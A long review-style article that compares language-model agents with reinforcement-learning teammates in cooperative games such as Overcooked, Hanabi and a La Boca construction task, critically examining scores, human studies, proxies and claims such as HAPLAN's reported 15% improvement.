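The contribution rate in the table is the share of necessary steps in the team's delivered burgers that the AI partner carried out. A beef burger has five such steps: cooking the beef, adding the beef, adding the bread, using a plate and serving. A partner that does three of these contributes 60%. For the rankings, a first place earned four points and a last place earned one, and the points were summed over all participants on the map.

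| Map and partner | Team score | Agent contribution rate | Ranking for cooperation | Ranking for preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Counter Circuit* | | | | |
| ReAct | 99.0 | 51% | 88 | 88 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 53% | 79 | 80 |
| DPT-Agent without habit inference | 103.2 | 62% | 86 | 91 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 62% | 107 | 101 |
| *New Asymmetric Advantages* | | | | |
| ReAct | 115.0 | 49% | 65 | 63 |
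| Reflexion | 119.7 | 51% | 78 | 73 |
| DPT-Agent without habit inference | 152.0 | 62% | 94 | 95 |
| DPT-Agent | 160.6 | 59% | 83 | 89 |

DPT-Agent had the highest average score on both maps. On New Counter Circuit, it led the ReAct and Reflexion agents by less than the points for one typical burger. On New Asymmetric Advantages, it led them by the points for about two burgers, and the version of DPT-Agent without habit inference did nearly as well.

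Inferring the partner's habits added between eight and nine points on each map. That is less than half the value of a burger and about the size of the standard errors, which ranged from 5 to 8 points for the two versions of DPT-Agent. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the averages alone are weak evidence. An analysis of how much each person's score changed between the two versions would be more convincing.

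On New Asymmetric Advantages, people ranked DPT-Agent without habit inference above the full version, even though they scored slightly less with it. The simpler version received 94 points for cooperation against 83 for the full one, and 95 for preference against 89. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like a partner that does more of the work, since the simpler version contributed 62% and the full one 59%. That would also fit the other map, where the two contributed equally and people ranked the full version first. But the differences are small. Across 32 people, the six-point gap in preference averages about a fifth of a place in the ranking per person.

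### How much of the play was scripted

Neither study included a reinforcement-learning teammate, so neither shows whether people would do better with these agents than with a partner trained using a method such as Fictitious Co-Play.

In both studies, scripts also found the routes and made every move for all the partners that people played with. In the second study, the scripts could choose the jobs as well. A high score for such a partner therefore partly reflects the researchers' knowledge of the game.

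Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest how large that part can be. They first had their agents play alone in the Counter Circuit kitchen. The finite-state machine, with no language model, scored 65 points, more than any of the language model agents. The best of those was DPT-Agent running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70b, with 60 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the human study, DPT-Agent scored only 21. An agent playing alone can't benefit from adapting to a partner, so the language model might still be useful in a team. The human study can't show whether it is, because none of its four partners was the finite-state machine by itself.

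The ReAct agent's scores also suggest that adding a finite-state machine helps. Running on GPT-4o-mini with scripted partners on the first map, the agent averaged −7 points, 60 fewer than DPT-Agent. For the study with people, Zhang and colleagues added a finite-state machine to the ReAct and Reflexion agents, and the ReAct agent then scored only 12 points below DPT-Agent on the same map. The machine may not explain the whole change, because people are more flexible than the scripted partners, each of which could do only one job.

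The hand-written usefulness scores probably matter in the Hierarchical Language Agent too. When Li and colleagues removed the part of DPMT that models the partner, DPMT chose macro actions using the small model's own probabilities and averaged 9 points on Quick. The silent Hierarchical Language Agent, which also uses a small model but adjusts its choices with the hand-written scores, averaged 87. The two agents differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

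These designs are still fair to use as partners, since it makes no difference to the human player whether a script or a neural network brings the lettuce. But the learned teammate usually had to work out for itself how to walk around a counter. When a study reports that a "language model agent" beat such a teammate, the reader needs to know what the scripts did, and ideally how well they would have done alone.

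### Language models combined with reinforcement learning

Some partners belong to both groups. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) describes a partner that learns by reinforcement, with a language model influencing which convention it learns. The method, instructRL, is meant to keep self-play from settling on a convention that would confuse a person.

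Hu and Sadigh explain it with a small game. Five balls lie on a table, each worth +1 or −1 point. Only Alice can see their values. She calls out a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. The natural convention is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. But two programs that had learned together could do just as well with a code in which "one" means ball 4 and "two" means ball 3, and ordinary training produced arbitrary codes like this.

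To steer the training, the researchers gave Bob the written instruction "I should select the same number as my partner." A language model took the instruction and Alice's latest number as input and estimated the probability of each of Bob's possible actions. During training, Bob chose the action with the highest value of *Q* + λ log *p*, where *Q* is the reward Bob has learned to expect from the action, *p* is the language model's probability for that action, and λ sets how much weight the language model's probability gets.

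Suppose Alice says "one", and taking either ball 1 or ball 4 could be part of a perfect code, so *Q* is the same for both. If the language model gives ball 1 a probability of 0.8 and ball 4 a probability of 0.05, then with λ at 0.25, the value Hu and Sadigh used, the second term is about −0.06 for ball 1 and −0.75 for ball 4. Bob therefore takes ball 1, which establishes the natural code. Alice and Bob learned this code in all ten training runs. The language model was too weak to work out when Bob should stop, so Bob learned that from the rewards.

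For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions. One told the agent to play the cards indicated by a colour hint, and the other did the same for number hints. The language model received only the instruction and the partner's last action, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether to play a particular card. The researchers collected all these answers before training began, so no language model has to respond during a game and latency isn't a problem. Agents trained with and without instructions both scored about 24 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but the instructed agents relied much more on the kind of hint they had been told to use.

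Ten people then played one game with each of three partners, in random order. One partner was an ordinary learned agent. The other two had trained with instructions, and participants saw the instruction for only one of them.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

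Training an agent with an instruction didn't help people who hadn't seen the instruction. The large improvement came from telling people what convention their partner followed. Lost games counted as zero in this study, and the average scores without them were much closer, at 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. Knowing the convention therefore mainly kept teams from losing all three lives. When participants had read the instruction, they also rated the instructed agents as more predictable and trustworthy.

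Participants received no description of the ordinary agent's convention, so the study can't show whether one would have helped as much. Such a description might be harder to write, since the ordinary agent mixed colour and number hints. The benefit of shared information also isn't specific to language models. A researcher could give the player a written description of a learned teammate's habits, just as the language model agent in Guan and colleagues' experiment discussed a plan with the player before each round.

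In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods the other way round. They used reinforcement learning to train four skills for a shooting game: moving to the target zone, fighting, defending the zone, and retreating to recover health. A language model then chose a skill for each of two teammates about twice a second, while the skills controlled the characters' movements 12.5 times a second. To keep the model's answers fast, they prompted it to reply with two numbers and no reasoning. They also included instructions on when to use each skill, so this system had some hand-written strategy as well.

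In games between AI teams, the combined system won 67% of its matches against a single learned policy for the whole game and lost 19%. Against hand-written rules that switched between the same four tactics, it won 46% and lost 52%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Dividing the game into skills may therefore explain much of the system's advantage over the single policy, since the fixed rules, with the same division, did at least as well.

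Fifteen people also played against all three AI teams. The combined system won 25.6% of games against the human teams, the hand-written rules won 13.3%, and the single learned policy won 1.1%. Nine of the 15 people chose the combined system as the most human-like opponent, though its average rating for human-likeness was only 2.8 out of 5.

Hösch and colleagues didn't test the system as a teammate for people, and its success as an opponent may not carry over. Some participants found it more human because it was a bit unpredictable. Unpredictability makes an opponent more interesting, but in a shared kitchen the other chef might not know where to stand.

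## Testing each partner's skill before people play with it

A team score comes from two players, so it can't show how good either of them is. If a person and an AI chef deliver seven soups, the person may have made most of them, or may have spent the round blocking a chef that could have delivered more alone. Ratings are also ambiguous, because people may like a partner that plays well, or one that is friendly and does less than they realize. Researchers therefore need a measure of the partner's skill that doesn't depend on the people in the study.

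### Three tests without people

*Self-play* pairs an agent with a copy of itself, mainly to test whether it can play the game at all. Some trained teammates can't. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, agents that Chirra and colleagues trained with the maximum-entropy method averaged 1 point with their own copies, compared with 172 for agents trained with plain self-play. An agent that weak will do badly with anyone, so its scores with other partners are little use for judging how well it adapts. A high self-play score is harder to interpret, because a copy shares all of the agent's habits.

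*Play with unfamiliar agents* removes that advantage. The partners usually come from separate runs of the same training method, so the test exposes private signals that developed in only one run, but not habits common to all runs. Partners built differently make the test harder and more informative.

*Play with a human proxy* comes closest to play with a person, provided the proxy behaves like one. Even a good result only predicts how the partner will do with people, and the prediction can be wrong. In the construction task, the partner that did better in simulation did worse with people.

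The same agent can score very differently on the three tests. Chirra and colleagues ran all three in two-player Hanabi, with two kinds of partner based on human play. One was a set of bots that learned from more than 147,000 games between people and came from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The other was a hand-written bot that follows H-group Level 1, a published set of conventions that many players use. They scored a game as zero if the team lost all its lives.

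| Agent | With its own copy | With separately made agents of the same kind | With bots that imitate people | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

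The first two agents learned by reinforcement. High-entropy self-play rewards an agent for varying its choices during training. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past moves as if its partner had made them at random, so that it doesn't rely on private codes. The next two agents are programs that a language model wrote before play began. The last is a neural network that learned in self-play and was penalized for departing from the moves of a program written by GPT-6 Astra, which had a written copy of the conventions.

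The high-entropy agent is nearly perfect in the first two columns, but its score drops by more than half with the bots that imitate people. Claude's program scores nearly eight points higher with those bots, but a researcher who ran only the first two tests would have ranked it well below the high-entropy agent.

The last two columns also differ from each other. Off-belief learning and Claude's program score about the same with the bots that imitate people, but almost ten points apart with the convention bot. The result of a proxy test therefore depends on whose play the proxy represents. An agent might suit casual players but confuse members of a Hanabi club, or the other way round.

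### The early claims for language models

ProAgent was one of the first language model agents to outscore trained agents as a teammate in Overcooked. It was tested with five kinds of learned agent, including ones trained with plain self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy methods. The researchers paired all six agents with each other in both starting positions and ran five games per pairing. From the first position, ProAgent had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens. In Counter Circuit it averaged 126 points, compared with 96 for the best learned agent.

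From the second position, ProAgent led in only three of the five kitchens. In Forced Coordination it averaged 31 points, while an agent that had trained in a population of other agents averaged 62. ProAgent also played with human proxies, but not with people, and did better than the learned agents in four of the five kitchens.

Some of ProAgent's success may also have come from its scripts. A path-finding program carried out the agent's plans and looked for another route when a partner blocked the way. When the language model had no clear goal, the program moved the agent at random, which helped break deadlocks with rigid partners.

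*LLM-Coordination* (2023) tested language models in several cooperative games and tried adding steps for the model to reason and check its own answers. Its best agent for two-player Hanabi averaged 13.3 points out of 25. Both systems predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Trained teammates have also improved since then, so neither result reliably shows how the two kinds of partner compare today.

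### How well language models play Hanabi

The largest test of language models in Hanabi is *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026). It tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. Each team consisted of separate copies of the same model, so this was a self-play test. The best models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged between about 15 and 18 points.

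For comparison, the researchers collected 80,699 scores that people had logged on BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game players. The best models scored near the lower quartile, so about three-quarters of the human scores were as high or higher.

Two details of the method may overstate the models' skill. Teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had already earned, whereas people following the published rules would have recorded a zero. The best scores also came when the game software listed the colours and numbers each card could still be, given earlier hints. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3's average score fell by about 1.2 points, and the averages for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each fell by about 3.7.

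The test set-up can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Ramesh and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 points in the two-player game in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 in their own test with a simple prompt. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't play.

A small test with unfamiliar partners also placed one Grok-3-mini in teams of the weaker o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the all-o4-mini and all-Grok teams. Trained Hanabi agents often do much worse with strangers than with copies of themselves, so the result is encouraging for language models, though it comes from only one pair.

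Scores have risen since. The best program written by Chirra and colleagues' language models averaged 21.9 points when paired with a copy of itself, even with lost games counted as zero. That is within the roughly 18 to 23 points that Ramesh and colleagues give for experienced human players. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged 6.9 points when paired with each other, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people over 25 games.

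### Two papers that seem to disagree

Two papers from November 2026, with overlapping authors, reached apparently opposite conclusions about how well language models coordinate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models struggle even in tiny games, while Chirra and colleagues found that language models coordinate better than trained agents in much larger ones.

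#### Cat & Dog

The clearest failures in the first paper come from a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can end the game early and earn a point or less.

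Using the light has no point penalty, but Alice and Bob have never agreed on what it means. If *p* is the probability that they read it the same way, and Bob guesses, the team can expect 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the light is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.75. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either code have a *p* of 0.5 and can expect 0 points from the light.

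Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, found no inherent reason to prefer either code but chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the light as a natural warning and guessed dog. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53% of games when it played with itself. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each failed often in seven of nine small games.

Newer models didn't reliably do better. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11%. Claude Opus 5 never removed it on its lowest reasoning setting but did in 74% of trials on its highest. The small model Qwen3-14B chose the wall in more than 95% of trials when Alice saw a dog, so general ability is a poor guide to this skill.

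A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions solved Cat & Dog for every pair of models tested. But it made agents too cautious in a ten-round version with different symbols, where a pair has time to establish a code. GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points in that version without the instruction, but only 50 with it, because it took the safe option every round.

#### Programs that write and revise

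Chirra and colleagues gave each language model up to two hours to write a program, test it in games and correct it. They told the models that the real partners would be independently written programs, but allowed testing only in self-play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where separately trained self-play agents averaged −81 points when paired together, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172.

The maximum-entropy agents had barely learned most of these kitchens, so outscoring them means little. Claude's programs had a more meaningful lead in the kitchen where self-play reached 172. They averaged 196 there, about four soups more than the best trained agents, which averaged 112 with separately trained partners.

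The models might also have known the kitchens from their training data. Both Claude models that the researchers questioned could name all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, but its programs did better than the trained agents in all six.

#### What differs between them

One difference is that the models in Hayler and colleagues' tests either chose each move directly or wrote a program in one attempt, with no chance to try it out. Chirra and colleagues compared programs written in one attempt with revised programs, and revision improved scores with unfamiliar partners in 25 of 30 cases. In the kitchen where self-play agents averaged −81, revision raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 69 to 155.

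The models also differed. Most of Hayler and colleagues' results come from GPT-5.2 and others of its generation. Even without revision, GPT-6 Astra's single attempts beat the best trained agents in nine of ten game settings. Weaker models gained less from the chance to revise. GPT-5.6 Luna's revised programs averaged only 8 points when paired with each other, in the kitchen where GPT-5.6 Sol's reached 155.

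The tasks also differ in how much they reward adapting to a partner during a game. Cat & Dog ends after one guess, so a program can't correct a wrong assumption about its partner. A game of OvercookedV2 lasts hundreds of steps, so a program can watch its partner and change its approach. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs estimates how quickly its partner adds ingredients and uses this to decide when to press a button that displays the recipe. Another stops relying on hints and presses a recipe button if its partner seems inactive for too long.

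The two results are compatible because strong models can write flexible partners when they have time to test them and the game lets the players adjust, but may still act as if a stranger shares their private code. Hayler and colleagues tried newer models mainly as direct players in Cat & Dog, and Chirra and colleagues didn't include that game, so it is unknown whether revision would fix the problem there.

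When people play, a partner in a shared kitchen usually has time to recover from a misunderstanding, but a Hanabi player who misreads one hint may lose a card that the team can't replace.

### How human is the human proxy?

The standard human proxies in Overcooked come from very few games. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* had five recorded games per kitchen for building the test proxy, and three for Forced Coordination. Since each game has two players, a proxy reflects the habits of at most ten people.

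A proxy can also differ from the people it stands for. Carroll and colleagues found that their model of human play predicted real people's moves much less accurately than the proxy's. The model was still useful for training teammates, but a test needs a more accurate proxy to rank partners of similar skill.

A clumsy proxy also lowers every partner's score. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained an extra agent with the test proxy and used its score as a rough ceiling for any teammate paired with that proxy. The self-play agents scored well below this ceiling, so the proxy's mistakes didn't fully explain their poor results.

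Liang and colleagues warn that proxy tests can unfairly favor an agent trained with a model that imitates human players, because the agent can learn to exploit the similar model used in the test. They therefore left such agents out of their proxy comparison and judged them by their games with people.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* introduces bots meant to be a better proxy for human Hanabi players. Pure imitation tends to produce a weak player, because small errors lead to situations that the recorded games don't cover. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning while keeping the bots close to human play. This made the bots stronger, perhaps too strong for some purposes. They average 23.8 points when playing with copies of themselves, above the range for experienced players, so they are a poor model of a beginner.

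One experiment suggests that learning from human games can work very well in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two learned agents and a group of human experts each played with people they didn't know. Every expert had more than 500 hours of experience, and random usernames hid which players were AI. Both agents, including one trained simply to play well with an imitation of human players, outscored the experts.

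The result is better evidence about playing with strangers than about Hanabi skill in general, because advanced players don't often play the two-player version and many usually play with people they know. It still shows that a reinforcement-learning teammate can be a very strong partner for people. Few comparisons with language models have included a teammate of that standard.

#### Language models as stand-ins for people

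Language models could replace recordings altogether, since a researcher can ask one what a person would do in any situation. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* tested this idea with a game in which two hunters on a small grid each choose to pursue a stag or a hare. The stag gives each hunter 5 points if both pursue it, while a hare is worth 1 point and can be caught alone. In each of 15 positions, the models received the hunters' distances from the animals and chose a target.

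The researchers compared these choices with those of game-theory experts and 30 ordinary participants. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The larger Llama model scored 0.60 with the experts, while the ordinary participants scored 0.07. The model's choices were therefore fairly close to an expert's but not to a typical player's.

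Telling the model to be "risk averse" or "risk seeking" shifted its choices and made its range of behaviour more like the participants'. But to use this in a test, a researcher would need to know how many cautious and bold players to include. The model also made its choices from still positions, which is much simpler than reacting to a moving partner for several minutes.

A language model proxy could also favour language model partners. Chirra and colleagues note that shared knowledge from training may help separately written programs coordinate. If the proxy and the partner were trained on much of the same text, they may interpret a move the same way when a person would interpret it differently. This would bias a comparison with reinforcement-learning teammates.

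### The models that people have played with

The language models in the human studies are much weaker than those in these recent skill tests. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a small Llama 2 model, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. The newest model in the human studies, GPT-5.4 nano, is also small.

No single test covers all these models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi test, models that answer without long reasoning, including GPT-4o (the larger relative of GPT-4o-mini), averaged below 10 points. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, among the strongest models of late 2026, average about 20 under a stricter scoring rule. Size also matters within a generation. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 13.8 points when paired with copies of themselves, while those written by the larger GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 21.9.

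A poor result for a language model agent in one of the older human studies is therefore weak evidence about what a current model could do. A good result may not carry over to a stronger model either, because a larger model may respond too slowly to direct a chef in real time, and people may react differently to a partner that does more of the work.

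## Comparing team scores when people play with both

Two studies report team results for people playing with a language model agent and with a reinforcement-learning teammate. In Guan and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, people at first scored about the same with the language model agent as with the best reinforcement-learning teammate, but by the third round they scored slightly higher with the language model agent. In the construction task that Mangalindan and colleagues published in August 2026, people did far better with the language model agent than with the reinforcement-learning teammate.

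Guan and colleagues' model plans before the round starts, and the players in the construction task take turns, so neither study required a language model to reason while the game continued. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much latency would hurt a team in a real-time kitchen game.

### A plan before each round

Guan and colleagues call their agent HAPLAN. Before a round, the player tells it in ordinary language how they would like to divide the work. ChatGPT writes a plan for both chefs, and the player reads it and asks for changes. Once the round begins, two small neural networks carry out the AI's half of the plan.

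ChatGPT writes the plan in five separate chats and uses each answer in the later ones. In one of the researchers' examples, the kitchen has three pots, and the player asks the AI to make onion soup in the left pot and deliver the soup from the middle one.

1. The first chat picks out the AI's jobs, which are onions for the left pot and deliveries from the left and middle pots.
2. The second gives the remaining jobs to the player: onions for the middle and right pots, and deliveries from the right pot.
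3. The third decides where to fetch things. It counts the squares between the pot and each supply of onions, and picks the supply that is two squares away over the one that is three squares away.
4. The fourth estimates how long each job will take.
5. The fifth puts the jobs in order.

Guan and colleagues tested ten kinds of request, such as "put ingredients in one pot and deliver nothing". A single chat handling all the steps never produced a correct plan for four of them. With the problem split across chats, the best version was right 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the request. Some plans were still wrong, so the player's review matters. In one example, the player corrected a plan that sent the AI to an unsuitable supply of onions in the bottom left corner.

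The finished plan is a list of simple instructions, such as fetching a tomato from one square and delivering it to another. Separate networks handle fetching and delivering. Guan and colleagues trained both to imitate people, using about 50 recorded demonstrations of each skill. The other chef moved at random during these recordings so that the networks would learn to cope with a partner in unexpected places.

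HAPLAN is a language model planner with learned movement skills. It had a training advantage over the three learned teammates in the experiment, which had no human recordings to learn from.

### Scores over three rounds

Guan and colleagues compared HAPLAN with teammates trained by Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and hidden-utility self-play. All three had the same amount of training and partner pools of the same size. The 12 volunteers played three rounds with a partner in a given kitchen.

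Two of the five kitchens were the standard layouts Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. In Soup Coordination, the chefs work in mirror-image kitchens and share a pot between them. Distant Tomato also separates the chefs and puts the tomatoes far from the pots. In Many Orders, the chefs share a kitchen with three pots.

| Round and partner | Counter Circuit | Asymmetric Advantages | Soup Coordination | Distant Tomato | Many Orders | Average |
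|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Round 1* | | | | | | |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 120 | 336 | 192 | 314 | 329 | 258 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 140 | 346 | 184 | 310 | 318 | 260 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 140 | 350 | 184 | 330 | 340 | 269 |
| HAPLAN | 138 | 338 | 192 | 324 | 349 | 268 |
| *Round 2* | | | | | | |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 138 | 350 | 194 | 338 | 340 | 272 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 154 | 350 | 186 | 332 | 342 | 273 |
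| Hidden-utility self-play | 154 | 362 | 196 | 348 | 372 | 286 |
| HAPLAN | 160 | 360 | 204 | 356 | 382 | 292 |
| *Round 3* | | | | | | |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 136 | 350 | 198 | 336 | 349 | 274 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 158 | 368 | 196 | 340 | 350 | 282 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 160 | 368 | 198 | 352 | 376 | 291 |
| HAPLAN | 168 | 384 | 214 | 370 | 414 | 310 |

The next table gives HAPLAN's lead over whichever learned teammate did best in the same kitchen and round.

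| Kitchen | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | −2 points (−1%) | +6 (+4%) | +8 (+5%) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | −12 (−3%) | −2 (−1%) | +16 (+4%) |
| Soup Coordination | 0 | +8 (+4%) | +16 (+8%) |
| Distant Tomato | −6 (−2%) | +8 (+2%) | +18 (+5%) |
| Many Orders | +9 (+3%) | +10 (+3%) | +38 (+10%) |

In the first round, HAPLAN had no overall advantage, even though players had already discussed a plan with it. In the second round, it led in four kitchens, by 4% or less. Guan and colleagues write that it had the highest score in Asymmetric Advantages from the second round on, but in their figures it is two points behind the hidden-utility teammate in the second round.

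By the third round, it led on team score in every kitchen, by the equivalent of less than one soup in four of them and almost two soups in Many Orders.

#### Where the 15% comes from

In their abstract, Guan and colleagues claim an average improvement of 15% over the state of the art with real people. They don't define the comparison, and they repeated the figure without explanation in the abstract of a 2024 workshop version.

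Their table doesn't support that claim. Averaged over the five kitchens, HAPLAN was level with the hidden-utility teammate, the strongest of the three learned partners, in round one. It was 2% ahead in round two and 7% ahead in round three, for a lead of 3% over all three rounds. Even against Fictitious Co-Play, the weakest of the three, its third-round lead was only 13% or 14%, depending on how one averages the kitchens.

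Two other calculations come close to 15%. HAPLAN's average rose by 15.6% from the first round to the third, but this compares HAPLAN only with itself, and people also improved with the learned teammates over the same rounds, by 6% to 9%. In the test with scripted partners, HAPLAN scored highest in nine of the ten pairings and its average was 14% above the hidden-utility teammate's, but the abstract reports the 15% for real people.

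HAPLAN's lead was probably larger with scripted partners because a script never adjusts. In Distant Tomato, with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, HAPLAN averaged 210 points, the hidden-utility teammate 149 and Fictitious Co-Play 39. When people played in the same kitchen, the three averaged 324, 330 and 314 in the first round. A person who sees a teammate struggling with tomatoes can make onion soup instead, which hides most of the difference between the AI teammates.

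#### Why the lead grew

The trained teammates kept the same policy in every round, so only the person could learn. With HAPLAN, the person could also change what the partner did.

In a longer test by Guan and colleagues, volunteers played five rounds in Asymmetric Advantages. One player started by giving each chef a pot, then noticed that delivering soup took them less time than placing onions, while the opposite was true for the AI. In the next round, they asked the AI to place the onions and took over the deliveries. The player then had to wait with an empty dish while the soup cooked, so they started adding an onion to the pot before fetching the dish.

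In this example, the player came up with the ideas and the language model turned them into a plan the AI would follow. With a silent teammate, the player could still have taken over the deliveries, but would have had to hope that the AI noticed and left the deliveries to the player. The large third-round lead in Many Orders may have a similar cause, since Guan and colleagues report that people wanted to keep all three pots in use and could tell HAPLAN to help.

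The scores also fit a simpler explanation, which is that discussing a plan before each round makes players think about strategy. They might have improved just as much by writing a plan for themselves before playing with a learned teammate.

#### How firm the result is

In every kitchen except Soup Coordination, HAPLAN's third-round lead is smaller than the spread that Guan and colleagues report around HAPLAN's average. In Many Orders, for example, the lead is 38 points and the spread is 57. They give no significance tests for the human scores. HAPLAN came first in all five kitchens, which is somewhat reassuring, but the results aren't independent if the same volunteers played in several of them.

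Guan and colleagues also don't say how many games each average covers. It can't be one game by each of the 12 volunteers, because scores come in multiples of 20 and twelve such scores can't average 138. They don't report the order in which people played with the partners either. Since people gained 6% to 9% from two rounds of practice with a learned teammate, an unbalanced order could produce a lead as large as HAPLAN's, or hide a larger one.

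One strength of the study is that its learned teammates played well. The hidden-utility teammate averaged 376 points in the third round of Many Orders, close to the 383 that Yu and colleagues reported with people in their own three-pot kitchen. HAPLAN therefore did at least as well as a properly trained teammate of its time.

Training methods have improved since then. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested three newer learned teammates with 66 people. The best averaged 476 points, and one trained with Liang and colleagues' generated partners averaged 356. These scores can't be compared directly with HAPLAN's because they come from a different experiment, but the 34% gap between these two recent teammates is about five times HAPLAN's final lead over an older learned teammate. HAPLAN's language model, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, is just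 as dated.

### The construction task

Mangalindan and colleagues based their task on La Boca, a board game in which two players sit on opposite sides of a structure and build it together. Their version has nine coloured pieces and a building space of 4 × 4 × 4 cells. Each player has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and can't see the other's picture. The pair succeeds when all the pieces are in place and both views match the pictures. On a turn, a player can place a piece, remove one or wait. Every part of a piece must rest on the ground or on something else.

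More than one structure may fit both pictures, so the players have to agree on one without knowing exactly what the other needs.

#### The three robot partners

Five graduate students aged 25 to 30 each did the task with a robot arm under three conditions, in random order. Two of the robot's controllers used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that the researchers chose to limit delay and cost. On each turn, the full version works as follows:

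1. It estimates which picture the person has. For each of four possible pictures, the model predicts what a person with that picture would do, and compares this with what the person has done. The controller repeats this step only every second turn.
2. It chooses a short-term goal for the structure.
3. It proposes a piece and a position.
4. An ordinary program checks whether the move is physically possible. If it isn't, the program reports the broken rule and the model tries again.

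The person can also speak to the robot. When the person makes a suggestion, such as where to put a piece, the controller turns it into a possible move, then accepts, changes or rejects that move. The robot can answer, ask questions and explain what it is doing. The second controller was identical except that it kept no estimate of the person's picture.

The third controller was a learned policy. Mangalindan and colleagues trained two policies together, one for each side of the structure. They updated one while the other stayed fixed, then swapped, and rewarded both for progress towards the two pictures. This is a form of self-play, since neither policy practised with any other partner. The researchers also blocked impossible moves for all three robots.

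#### Results with people

The table combines the results with people and the earlier simulations, which stopped after 15 steps.

| Pair | Trials completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two learned policies | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Two language model planners | 6 of 10 | 12 |
| One learned policy, one language model planner | 0 of 10 | 15 |
| Person and full language model version | 5 of 5 | 5.2 |
| Person and version without the estimate | 5 of 5 | 6.4 |
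| Person and learned policy | 1 of 5 | 10.2, including abandoned trials |

The 10.2 in the last row is the average number of steps across one completed trial and four abandoned ones, so it isn't a completion time. One person finished with the learned policy, in nine steps. The other four stopped after eight to fourteen steps, 10.5 on average, because the robot's behaviour frustrated them. They left the structure unfinished, so nobody knows how many steps they would have needed, or whether they would have finished at all. It would be wrong to conclude that the learned partner took twice as long as the full language model version.

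Four people finished with the language model partner but not with the learned one, and nobody did the reverse. The difference is striking, but the sample is tiny. If the two partners were equally good, all four results would favor the same partner about one time in eight.

The difference between the two language model versions is weaker still. The five participants took 26 steps in total with the full version and 32 with the version that didn't estimate their picture. The controller's confidence in the correct picture rose from 25% during the trials, but the trials were so short that it updated the estimate only twice.

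Mangalindan and colleagues planned to measure completion time as well, but they report only steps. A step with a language model may take much longer than one with a learned policy, so the study can't show which partner took less time.

#### Trust

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire for human–robot interaction, scored out of 100, before the experiment and after playing with each partner. The average score was 68.6 beforehand, 84.9 after the full language model version, 81.1 after the version without the estimate, and 57.1 after the learned policy.

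Participants trusted the robots they had succeeded with and lost trust in the one they had mostly failed with. The 3.8-point difference between the two language model versions is too small to interpret with five participants. Because participants rated each robot just after finishing or abandoning a build, the scores can't show whether they would have trusted a silent robot that succeeded or a talkative one that failed.

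### Why the better pair made the worse partner

In simulation, the two learned policies were clearly the best pair. If each step includes a turn by both players, as seems likely from the numbers, their average of five steps is the minimum a pair needs to place nine pieces. If the language model planners' failures count as 15 steps, their six successes averaged about ten steps.

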